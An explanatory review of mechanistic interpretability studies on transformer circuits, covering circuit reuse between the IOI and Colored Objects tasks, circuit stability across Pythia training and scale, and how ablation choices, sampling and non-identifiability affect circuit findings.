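Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) changed both the model and the task in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on their second task.

Merullo and colleagues first repeated the IOI analysis on GPT-2 medium, using path patching on 1,000 prompts. The model ranked the right name above the repeated one every time. They worked backwards from the logits and found heads that copy names, then inhibition heads that affect where the copying heads attend, then duplicate-token and induction heads. These heads carry out the main steps that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, so the algorithm replicated in the larger model.

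The negative heads' role changed, though. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the score of the right name. The negative head in GPT-2 medium, 19.1, attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's score instead, which helps the model. It had a larger effect on the logit difference than any other head. The model does worse without head 19.1, but someone who carried over the old label without checking would expect the model to do better.

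Merullo and colleagues call the third inhibition head 13.13 in their main text but 13.14 in an appendix, so anyone reusing the head list should check which is correct.

### From names to colours

The second task, Colored Objects, describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. A solved example comes first, to show that the answer should be a colour. The corrupted prompt asks about a different object. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

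Merullo and colleagues found a circuit with three steps:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads connect the object in the question to its earlier mention.
2. "Content gatherer" heads bring information about that object to the last token.
3. Mover heads attend to the colours and copy one into the output.

Repetition marks the name to avoid in IOI but the object whose colour the model should copy in Colored Objects, so the content gatherers replace the inhibition heads.

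To test the content gatherers, the researchers blocked attention from the last token to the question in heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. When they did the same to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers, accuracy averaged 49.9%, so the drop came from these particular heads and not from blocking attention in general.

### How much overlap chance would produce

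Merullo and colleagues report that the two circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. The total of 32 appears to include every head in either circuit, with 25 in both, four only in IOI (three inhibition heads and the negative head) and three only in Colored Objects (the content gatherers). That gives 29 heads for IOI and 28 for Colored Objects.

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in all. If someone picked two sets of these sizes at random, the expected number of shared heads would be

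29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1

Together, the two sets would contain about 55 distinct heads, so the overlap would be about 4%, compared with the 78% that Merullo and colleagues found.

Two circuits can easily share more heads than random selection would predict, however, because some heads may matter for almost every task. If both circuits were drawn at random from a smaller pool of N widely used heads, the expected overlap would be 812/N, or about 8 heads for a pool of 100 and 25 for a pool of about 32. The number of shared heads therefore rules out a random draw from the whole model, but the overlap could still come from a small set of heads that GPT-2 medium uses for nearly everything.

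Two comparison tasks help here. Merullo and colleagues also traced Greater-Than and a task that asks for capital cities, and reported that 22% and 25% of those circuits' components were also in the Colored Objects circuit. But each of these circuits includes nine MLPs, while the IOI and Colored Objects circuits contain only heads, so the MLPs could never match. Counting only heads gives a different picture:

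| Circuit | Heads | Also in Colored Objects | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 29 | 25 (86%) | 2.1 (7%) |
| Greater-Than | 9 | 4 (44%) | 0.7 (7%) |
| World capitals | 7 | 4 (57%) | 0.5 (7%) |

About half the heads in two apparently unrelated circuits also appear in the Colored Objects circuit, so a fair baseline for IOI's 86% overlap is closer to 50% than to 7%. This baseline is rough because both comparison circuits are small, but it suggests that much of the overlap comes from heads with general uses.

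Merullo and colleagues picked Colored Objects because they had noticed that its solution resembled the IOI algorithm, so 78% is not an estimate for a typical pair of tasks.

The rule for selecting heads also needs checking. Merullo and colleagues say they kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. With three stages, that allows about 24 heads per task, fewer than the 25 the tasks supposedly share. Anyone repeating the count should take the rule from the released code.

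The overlap shrinks in larger models. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on IOI are also in the top ten for Colored Objects, while in GPT-2 XL none are. Yet four of GPT-2 XL's top ten IOI heads act as mover heads on both tasks, and a fifth acts as a negative mover on both. Heads can therefore play the same role in two tasks even when the tasks have different top-ten heads.

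### Changing the attention of four heads

Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the unused part of the IOI circuit would work on colours. The three inhibition heads were active in Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. The researchers made these heads and head 19.1 split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads changed | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
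|---|---|
| none | 49.6% |
| head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| all four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. It is meant to show what the heads would do if they received the right signal. It isn't a practical way to improve the model, because someone has to know the wrong answers in advance.

The result for head 19.1 provides little evidence about transfer. This head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was almost bound to help. The inhibition heads provide a better test because the IOI analysis implies that intervening on them should make the mover heads, which come later in the model, attend less to the wrong colours.

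As predicted, the intervention reduced the mover heads' attention to wrong colours by an average of 8.7% and raised their attention to the right colour by 2.7%, measured on the 496 prompts that the model already answered correctly. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. A connection that researchers had found with names therefore also worked with colours, which is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the count of heads. A further control would be to force the same attention pattern on other heads in layers 12 and 13. If this also turned the mover heads away from the wrong colours, the effect would not be specific to the inhibition heads.

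The unmodified model does not use this connection well. Corrupting the inhibition heads' signal to the mover heads improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. The content gatherers are mostly in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, so Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about the right object may not be complete when the inhibition heads run.

### IOI across training and model size

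A circuit might also change as training continues. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied this with Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved checkpoints each, covering 300 billion tokens of training. They looked for circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks:

- IOI;
- Greater-Than;
- subject-verb agreement, such as "are" after "The keys on the cabinet";
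- gendered pronouns, such as "he" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't".

To save time, they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which scores edges using gradients averaged over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. They then kept the smallest set of high-scoring edges that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, a head that raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as 12 after 11. It lost this behaviour late in training, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady.

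To test whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step came from heads with the expected role:

share = total effect of heads with the expected role / total effect of all heads at that step

Both totals use absolute values, so positive and negative effects don't cancel. If all earlier heads together have an effect of 2.0 on the name movers, and the S-inhibition heads account for 1.2 of it, the share is 60%. The researchers calculated this share for the heads that act on the logits, on the name movers and on the S-inhibition heads.

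The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the logits. None changed sharply when heads swapped roles. This was true for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

| | During training | Across model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Individual heads | can swap roles | numbers not comparable |
| Types of head | name movers appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens | mostly the same, but Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit |
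| IOI algorithm | stable once formed | similar from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters |
| Number of components | can fluctuate widely | larger in larger models, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 |

This is good evidence that heads fill the same roles, but weaker evidence that they carry out exactly the same algorithm. The researchers selected the heads afresh at each checkpoint, so a steady share shows only that some heads filled each role. The selection was also fairly loose at the earliest step, where any head with an above-average score counted as an induction or duplicate-token head. A share of 60% leaves 40% of the effect to other heads, which could be doing something different.

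One class of heads again plays a different role than in GPT-2 small. Pythia's copy suppression heads help the model by making it less likely to predict the wrong name, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium.

Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability only on IOI and only in the Pythia models, which all had the same training data. They expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, could give different results.

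### Consistent across prompts, but not specific to a task

Neither study directly tests whether the recurring parts are specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, distinguish a circuit's consistency from its specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across prompts for one task, and specific if removing it damages that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

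The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions.

Li and Subramani scored every part of the model on each of 1,000 prompts per task and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits. They did this for whole components and, separately, for individual MLP neurons. The models have between 234 and 1,188 components but more than 229,000 neurons. The researchers computed the scores with EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with one that follows different rules for passing credit back through the network.

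Their measure of consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit:

reuse = average of |task circuit ∩ prompt circuit| / |prompt circuit|

If a prompt's circuit has 70 components and 62 are in the task's circuit, reuse for that prompt is 89%.

For specificity, they set the chosen parts to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts:

specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the other five circuits

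Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing any one of the other circuits lowers it by 55 points on average. The gap is only 5 points, so the addition circuit is barely more important for addition than the others.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
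| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were therefore consistent but not specific, and neuron circuits were the reverse. Using mean ablation instead of zero ablation made little difference, with component gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points. Sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tried only in Gemma 2 2B, behaved much like neurons.

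There were exceptions. Removing the IOI neuron circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged, so that circuit was neither consistent nor important. Addition had some components of its own. In a stricter test that counted only components present for every prompt, removing those in the addition circuit but not in a second task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on other tasks.

Li and Subramani also checked whether a circuit matters more than any other set of parts of the same size. They compared it with randomly chosen parts from outside the circuit, with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks:

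necessity = (accuracy without the random parts − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If accuracy is normally 100%, 80% with the random parts removed, and 20% with the circuit removed, necessity is 0.6. For components, average necessity was 0.56 with EAP-IG but only 0.11 with RelP. A circuit can pass this test without being specific to one task, because parts that every task needs would also score well.

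### Reused mechanism or parts that every task needs?

The lack of specificity comes largely from MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads sent 7.9 times as much attention to the start token as to the rest of the prompt, a common pattern that provides little information about any particular task.

Li and Subramani argue that earlier work, including Merullo and colleagues' study, did not separate a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. This is a fair criticism of the 78% figure. But Merullo and colleagues counted only heads, so a result about MLP blocks does not show that their 25 shared heads are equally general. They also intervened on the inhibition heads to test a particular connection, which they could not have done by counting shared parts.

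The size of the units could also explain some of the new result. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is about 23, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. The circuits EAP-IG produced for the two Gemma models were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks out of 26 must share at least 20, whatever the tasks are. Such a circuit also leaves too few other MLP blocks for a properly matched random control.

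A specificity gap can also be near zero because removing either of the two circuits breaks the model completely. Accuracy then falls to its minimum both times, even if the circuits do different things. Removing fewer parts would show whether this has happened.

Ablating only the shared heads would help settle the question for IOI and Colored Objects. The researcher would then measure the model's performance on the two tasks and on several unrelated tasks, as well as its loss on ordinary text, and repeat the measurements after ablating random heads from the same layers instead.

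| Effect on IOI and Colored Objects | Effect on unrelated tasks and ordinary text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| much larger than for random heads | small | the two tasks share a mechanism |
| much larger than for random heads | also large | the heads have general uses |
| about the same as for random heads | any | other parts can replace the shared heads, or the overlap matters little |

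Even the first outcome does not prove that the heads do the same job in both tasks. To show that, a researcher needs to test a prediction from one task that could fail on the other, such as where the mover heads will attend after the inhibition heads are changed.

### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Comparing separate models requires some way of matching their parts. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence:

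- **Function:** the parts do the same thing.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar depth.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relations:** they connect to other parts in the same way, as when a previous-token head feeds an induction head.
- **Configuration:** they have a similar geometric structure in their weights or activations.

Trott considers function the only criterion strictly necessary for a match, since different systems can do the same thing in different ways. Agreement on the other criteria makes a match more convincing.

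Trott tried out two of these, development and position, on 1-back heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. The study used nine versions of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Versions of the same size differed only in the random seed used for training. For each head *h*, Trott measured the average attention to the previous token in a sentence of *n* tokens:

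R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Here A_h(i, i − 1) is the attention weight from token *i* to the token before it. A score of 0.8 means the head gives 80% of its attention to the previous token.

The models developed 1-back heads at very similar points in training. Each model's highest score rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The position of the strongest head varied much more. In the smallest models, it was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

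Matching heads can be in different layers of two models, even when the models differ only in random seed. A search for a matching head should therefore cover every layer and test what each head does.

This study measured attention but did not test whether the heads affect the model's predictions, so it supports a claim about when an attention pattern appears but does not yet establish that the heads have the same function.

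### A test that does not need an explanation

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing that algorithm. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other.

Nobody can check every possible model, so their method, Congruity, uses a sample:

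1. Make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit. These changes should leave the algorithm alone.
2. Compare internal values. For each of the two models, check whether one variant is closer to another variant of the same model than to a variant of the other model. "Closer" means that a linear transformation can convert one set of values into the other more accurately.
3. Repeat for *n* rounds, with two comparisons per round, and count how often the variant of the same model is closer. Call this count *s*.

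The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models use the same algorithm, their variants should be hard to tell apart, so the variant of the same model should be closer about half the time. Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. The score is 1 if the variant of the same model is closer in 10 of them, 0.6 if it is closer in 14, and 0 if it is closer in all 20.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four that sort the list and two that count its entries, and made 100 transformers for each. Pairs of models with the same solution had high scores. Pairs with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting solution averaged 0.01. The score can therefore detect partial similarity as well as exact matches.

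Sun and Toneva then applied the method to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using 10 variants of each model and 200 sentences. Average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. They say this fits earlier findings that each family has a consistent circuit but the two circuits differ.

The pattern may also arise because models in one family share their training data and most of their design, which could make their internal values similar whatever algorithm they use. Tigges and colleagues describe Pythia's IOI circuit as having largely the same classes of head and steps as GPT-2's, so a score as low as 0.13 is surprising if the method measures only the algorithm. A better test would include two models from one family that solve a task differently, or two from different families that solve it in the same way.

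Congruity can also compare tasks within one model, where similarity between related models is not a problem. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it labels parts of speech. The score was 0.48 across all tokens and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend more on grammar. Such comparisons need a baseline, because without one a score of 0.5 could look like evidence of a shared algorithm, even though ordinary text scores 0.48.

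The method also depends on earlier circuit analyses. It creates the variants by changing parts outside the published circuit, so if that circuit leaves out something important, the variants may no longer use the same algorithm.

### Controls for a transfer claim

For a claim about the same heads:

- Fix the cut-off and the units before comparing circuits. Report heads and MLPs separately, and give the size of each circuit as well as the percentage they share.
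- Calculate the overlap expected by chance, then measure the overlap with several unrelated tasks in the same model.
- Ablate the task's own circuit, the circuits for other tasks, and random parts matched by type and layer. Use few enough parts that accuracy does not reach its minimum.

For a claim about the same roles:

- Search all layers of the new model, and repeat the original tests of what each head attends to and writes.
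- Check whether each head helps or hurts. Head 19.1 would pass a test for lowering the score of a name, but it lowers a different name from its counterparts in GPT-2 small.
- Test several random seeds where they exist, and at least one model from another family.

For a claim about the same algorithm:

- Use the old circuit to predict the result of a new intervention, and write the prediction down before running it.
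- Measure the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, and apply the same intervention to other heads in the same layers.
- Report how much of each step the known heads explain, so that readers can see how much room is left for another mechanism.
- Include a task or model that should not match. A test that finds the same algorithm everywhere can't show that a circuit has transferred.

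## Scoring a circuit so that the number can be compared with earlier ones

Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers make when they ablate part of a model to score a circuit, and changing any of them can change the score. If a new IOI circuit recovers 95% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, it may not be better than Wang and colleagues' circuit, which recovered 87%, because the two scores may come from different tests.

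### The six choices

| Choice | What it decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | how finely to divide the model | layers; heads and MLPs; separate query, key and value inputs; neurons; sparse features |
| Component type | what to replace | a node (a component's whole output), an edge, or a full path from input to output |
| Replacement value | what to put in its place | zero, an average, the value from another prompt, or noise |
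| Token positions | where to replace it | every position, or only those that the circuit doesn't use |
| Direction | which run to change | remove the signal from a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Set | which parts to change | the circuit, or everything outside it |

Replacing an edge is more precise than replacing a node, because it changes the input of only one later component. Full paths are more precise still, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical.

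The replacement value partly determines what the task is, because zero ablation also removes whatever the prompts have in common. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer built to output the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only useful information one of its edges carries is the position of each token. Positions are the same in clean and corrupted prompts, so replacing the edge's value with its corrupted one does no harm, and the circuit can omit the edge. Setting the value to zero destroys the positions, so the circuit has to include the edge. The model therefore has two correct circuits for the same task, one for each replacement value.

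The same question arises for indirect object identification (IOI). With mean ablation, the circuit only needs the parts that select the right name, while zero ablation also requires whatever makes the model output a name at all.

Direction and set combine to give four tests:

| Starting run | Change | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| clean | ablate the circuit | performance collapses |
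| clean | ablate everything else | performance survives |
| corrupted | restore the circuit's clean values | performance returns |
| corrupted | restore everything else | performance stays poor |

The second and third tests both measure how well the circuit reproduces the full model, but the third is more lenient when researchers replace nodes. A restored head sends its clean output to every later component, even along edges that the circuit leaves out.

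Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices:

| Subject | Parts replaced | Replacement | Positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | heads and neurons, as nodes | clean value | all | restore the circuit |
| Location of facts | layers, as nodes | clean value | specific | restore the circuit |
| IOI | heads, as nodes | average | specific | ablate everything else |
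| Automated search for edges | heads and MLPs, by edge | corrupted value | all | ablate everything else |
| Docstring | heads, as nodes | clean value | all | restore the circuit |
| Greater-Than | heads and MLPs, by path | corrupted value | all | ablate everything else |
| Sports Players | heads and MLPs, by path | corrupted value | specific | ablate everything else |

The headline scores for IOI and Greater-Than are close, at 87% and 89%, but they come from tests that differ in four of the six choices, and one test measures logits while the other measures probabilities.

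The Docstring entry needs checking against the original analysis. Miller and colleagues write in their comparison that the original analysis restored the circuit's clean values, but in an appendix to the same paper they write that it ablated everything outside the circuit.

### Three circuits under different tests

To see how much these choices matter, Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit again, changing one part of the method at a time.

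| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| ablate edges instead of nodes | much higher |
| use values from another prompt instead of averages | lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| ablate at every token position | lower |
| average over more three-name prompts | higher |
| use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | higher |
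| calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so testing edges at those positions matches their claim best. That test gave a median score well over 100%, while some other combinations of settings gave scores below zero. The original 87% also depended on averages over only about seven prompts per template, and a larger sample would have raised it.

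The order of averaging and dividing matters because the percentage becomes unstable when the full model's logit difference is small. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the percentage for that prompt is 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers of this size.

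Scores also varied widely between ordinary prompts, with an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) as wide as 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average even if it does better than the model on some prompts and worse on others.

For Docstring, the replacement value mattered most when Miller and colleagues ablated edges, where the circuit scored much higher with averages than with values from another prompt. Ablating at specific token positions also had a large effect, and the resulting low scores suggest that important computation happens at positions the published circuit leaves out. The original score of 58% came from ablating whole heads at every position, so it tested neither the edges nor the positions that the circuit specifies.

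The Sports Players task has three possible answers, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Accuracy was close to that when Miller and colleagues replaced all of the model's values with averages. When they used values from corrupted prompts instead, both the fully ablated model and the circuit had 0% accuracy. Each corrupted prompt names an athlete from a different sport, so the replacement values support a wrong answer. The original study was looking for where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found a full circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

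An edge test can score a circuit higher or lower than a looser test does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares edge tests with source-level tests, which keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. For one set of edges in each of five Pythia models, the source-level test gave accuracies of 51% to 99%, while the edge test gave 12% to 62%. The IOI circuit, by contrast, scored higher without the extra connections, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

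Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, the library that supplies the Greater-Than edge list, so that researchers can run such variants themselves. It supports zero, mean and other-prompt ablation, and includes several algorithms for finding circuits. One is ACDC, from Conmy and colleagues, which works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time and removing each edge whose ablation barely changes the result. On a two-layer model with half a million parameters, AutoCircuit ran ACDC much faster than the original code.

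AutoCircuit leaves out some edges that the original ACDC code includes for bookkeeping, so it is fairer to compare circuits by their share of all edges than by their raw edge counts.

### A test of 15,840 specifications

Miller and colleagues mostly tested circuits that others had found, but the same choices also affect which circuit a researcher finds. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied this for IOI in GPT-2 small. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would submit compatible accounts. Mahale pre-registered the study by publishing the plan and the thresholds for success before the main run.

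The plan crossed seven settings:

- seven objectives for finding edges;
- seven kinds of ablation;
- four kinds of corrupted prompt, for the five ablations that use them;
- four measures for scoring a circuit;
- three thresholds for deciding how many edges to keep;
- two versions of the prompts;
- five random seeds, which choose the sample of prompts.

Together these make 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One of the seven objectives crashed inside AutoCircuit every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these (52%). The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement, such as "late layers, few components".

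Mahale measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If circuit A has edges 1, 2, 3 and 4, and circuit B has edges 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two edges out of six, so the overlap is 33%. For the statements, Mahale used the flip rate, which is the share of pairs that disagree. If three analysts say "early layers" and two say "late layers", six of the ten possible pairs disagree, for a flip rate of 60%. For N statements, with n_c of each kind c, the formula is

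F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The median overlap was 4%, and the statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, for 41% of specifications, was that the behaviour is in the early layers and in many components. The second most common, for 28%, was that it is in the late layers and in few components.

Circuit size explains much of this disagreement. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a small circuit can't have a high Jaccard overlap with a very large one, even one that contains all of its edges. Mahale's counts by size imply that in about 47% of pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other. That difference in size alone limits their overlap to 4% or less, so the median is weak evidence of whether the methods agree on which edges matter most.

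Circuit size also explains much of the conflict between early and late layers. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges supported the same statement, and the counts show that it must have been the one about early layers. These circuits account for 87% of the support for that statement.

Mahale therefore removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the pre-registered threshold of 20%. But this average includes very large circuits, which produced no flips. Among circuits of equal size with up to 2,000 edges, the flip rate ranged from 34% to 58% when Mahale used the original statements. Published circuits are usually no larger than that (the IOI circuit has 963 edges), so 27.1% probably understates the problem for them.

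The discovered circuits were still more consistent than random sets of edges of the same size, with an average flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3%. But random sets of 1,000 or more edges touch every component, so they always produced the same statement. The comparison is more useful for circuits of 200 edges or fewer, where flip rates were 34% to 58% for discovered circuits and 64% to 73% for random ones.

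Agreeing on one setting would help only a little. Fixing the scoring measure had the largest effect, lowering the overall flip rate from 73.2% to 59.4%. Fixing the kind of ablation lowered it to 70.1%, and fixing the seed barely changed it.

All these percentages depend on which specifications are in the pool. Mahale discarded 78% of the specifications that scored circuits by sufficiency, but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which normally measures the damage from removing the circuit. As a result, comprehensiveness made up 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the planned 25%. The study is also a single-author preprint on one model and one task. Mahale planned a second run on Pythia-160M but had not done it by the 12 August 2026 version.

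### Do different circuits carry out the same computation?

Two circuits can share few edges and still describe the same mechanism. If a model has several routes that do the same job, a search may keep one route in one run and another in the next. Makou and colleagues argue that this happened in their experiments.

The researchers used a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five again. The model should then output the target. They drew the words from four bands, ranging from rare to common in Pythia's training data, and added a control condition that mixed all four. They ran ACDC on three samples of prompts per condition in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

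Depending on the model, circuits from the same band shared 38.5% to 79.5% of their edges, and circuits from different bands shared 36.6% to 76.3%. The choice of words therefore added only slightly to the variation between repeated runs.

To test whether the differing edges did different jobs, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared. They added the edges found in only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy:

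transfer = average gain on the other conditions / gain on its own condition

If edges found only with rare words raise accuracy by 50 points on rare words and by 47 points elsewhere, the transfer is 94%. Measured transfer ranged from 81% to 97%. The pattern was similar on subject-verb agreement, where transfer ranged from 94% to 99%.

To check that the method could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy the answer from the prompt after one cue and recall it from a memorised table after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. Edges found for one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer of −6%.

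The circuits in the main experiment were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with the two rarer bands were right on 92.1% of prompts with more common words, but circuits found with common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others.

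Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. The IOI circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but two circuits can agree often by chance. If each is right on 80% of prompts, independently of the other, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015.

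This result also casts doubt on one piece of evidence from Makou and colleagues. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. But these circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy, and chance alone would produce about 79% to 92% agreement at those accuracies. The transfer results don't depend on this comparison and are stronger evidence.

A low kappa doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ either. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and accuracy for the smallest circuits was about 51%, no better than guessing between two names, so these circuits may not describe any mechanism. Kappa was also low for the largest circuits, where accuracy was around 95%, but their few errors could come from the particular corrupted prompts used in the ablation. In Mahale's design the seed selects the prompts, so anyone repeating the test should run both circuits on the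 same ones.

The two studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues compared circuits from a single method and changed only the words. When they replaced ACDC with EAP-IG and kept the circuits the same size, accuracy in the four larger models fell from 88–96% to 2–15%. Even in this study, which argues for a single mechanism, circuits from different methods can therefore be far from interchangeable.

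A fairer test of Mahale's claim would include only circuits of equal size that preserve most of the model's performance. If edges found under one specification also improved circuits found under the others, the flip rate would overstate how much the differences between circuits matter.

### Too few prompts or no unique answer?

Circuits can vary because a researcher has tested too few prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

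They began by ablating individual edges in GPT-2 small and measuring the effect on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they instead estimated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient method that EAP-IG builds on, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

A small error in these averages can change which edges the circuit includes. If an edge has an average effect of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its standard error over 100 prompts is 0.05, so another edge with a true effect of 0.98 could easily score higher in a given sample. If the cut-off lies between them, the circuit will include one edge in some samples and the other in the rest.

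Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples, each the same size as the original set and made by drawing prompts from it at random, with repeats allowed. The resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average, compared with 79% for newly generated data sets and 80% for paraphrased prompts. The paraphrasing figure leaves out subject-verb agreement, so the three averages are not strictly comparable.

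For the instruction-tuned Llama model on IOI, one pair of methods produced circuits that overlapped by only 7%. These circuits had six and nine edges, so they shared one of 14 distinct edges. Across all the settings the researchers tried for this model and task, the circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. The low overlap therefore shows that the methods failed in different ways, and is little evidence of how much successful circuits differ.

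More prompts reduce sampling error, but they don't help if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Suppose heads A and B each copy the right name, and either is enough by itself. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B will both match the model on every prompt.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem in small networks trained on logical functions, where researchers can check every possible circuit. According to the summary by Makou and colleagues, the study found several circuits that made no errors, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

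Méloux and colleagues stress that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it. Increasing the number of prompts can help distinguish non-identifiability from sampling error. If the overlap between circuits approaches 100% as prompts are added, sampling error was the main problem. If the search keeps returning the same few competing circuits, non-identifiability is more likely. A stable result may still only mean that the algorithm always prefers one of several equally good circuits.

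### Guarantees against changes in the prompts

A researcher can also keep only the edges that appear consistently. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this idea into a mathematical guarantee that works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt from the data set with probability *p*.
2. Run the search on the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat with 1,000 random deletions and count how often each edge appears.
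4. Include an edge if its probability of appearing is above a threshold τ, and exclude it if its probability of being absent is above τ. Otherwise, make no decision and leave it out of the circuit.

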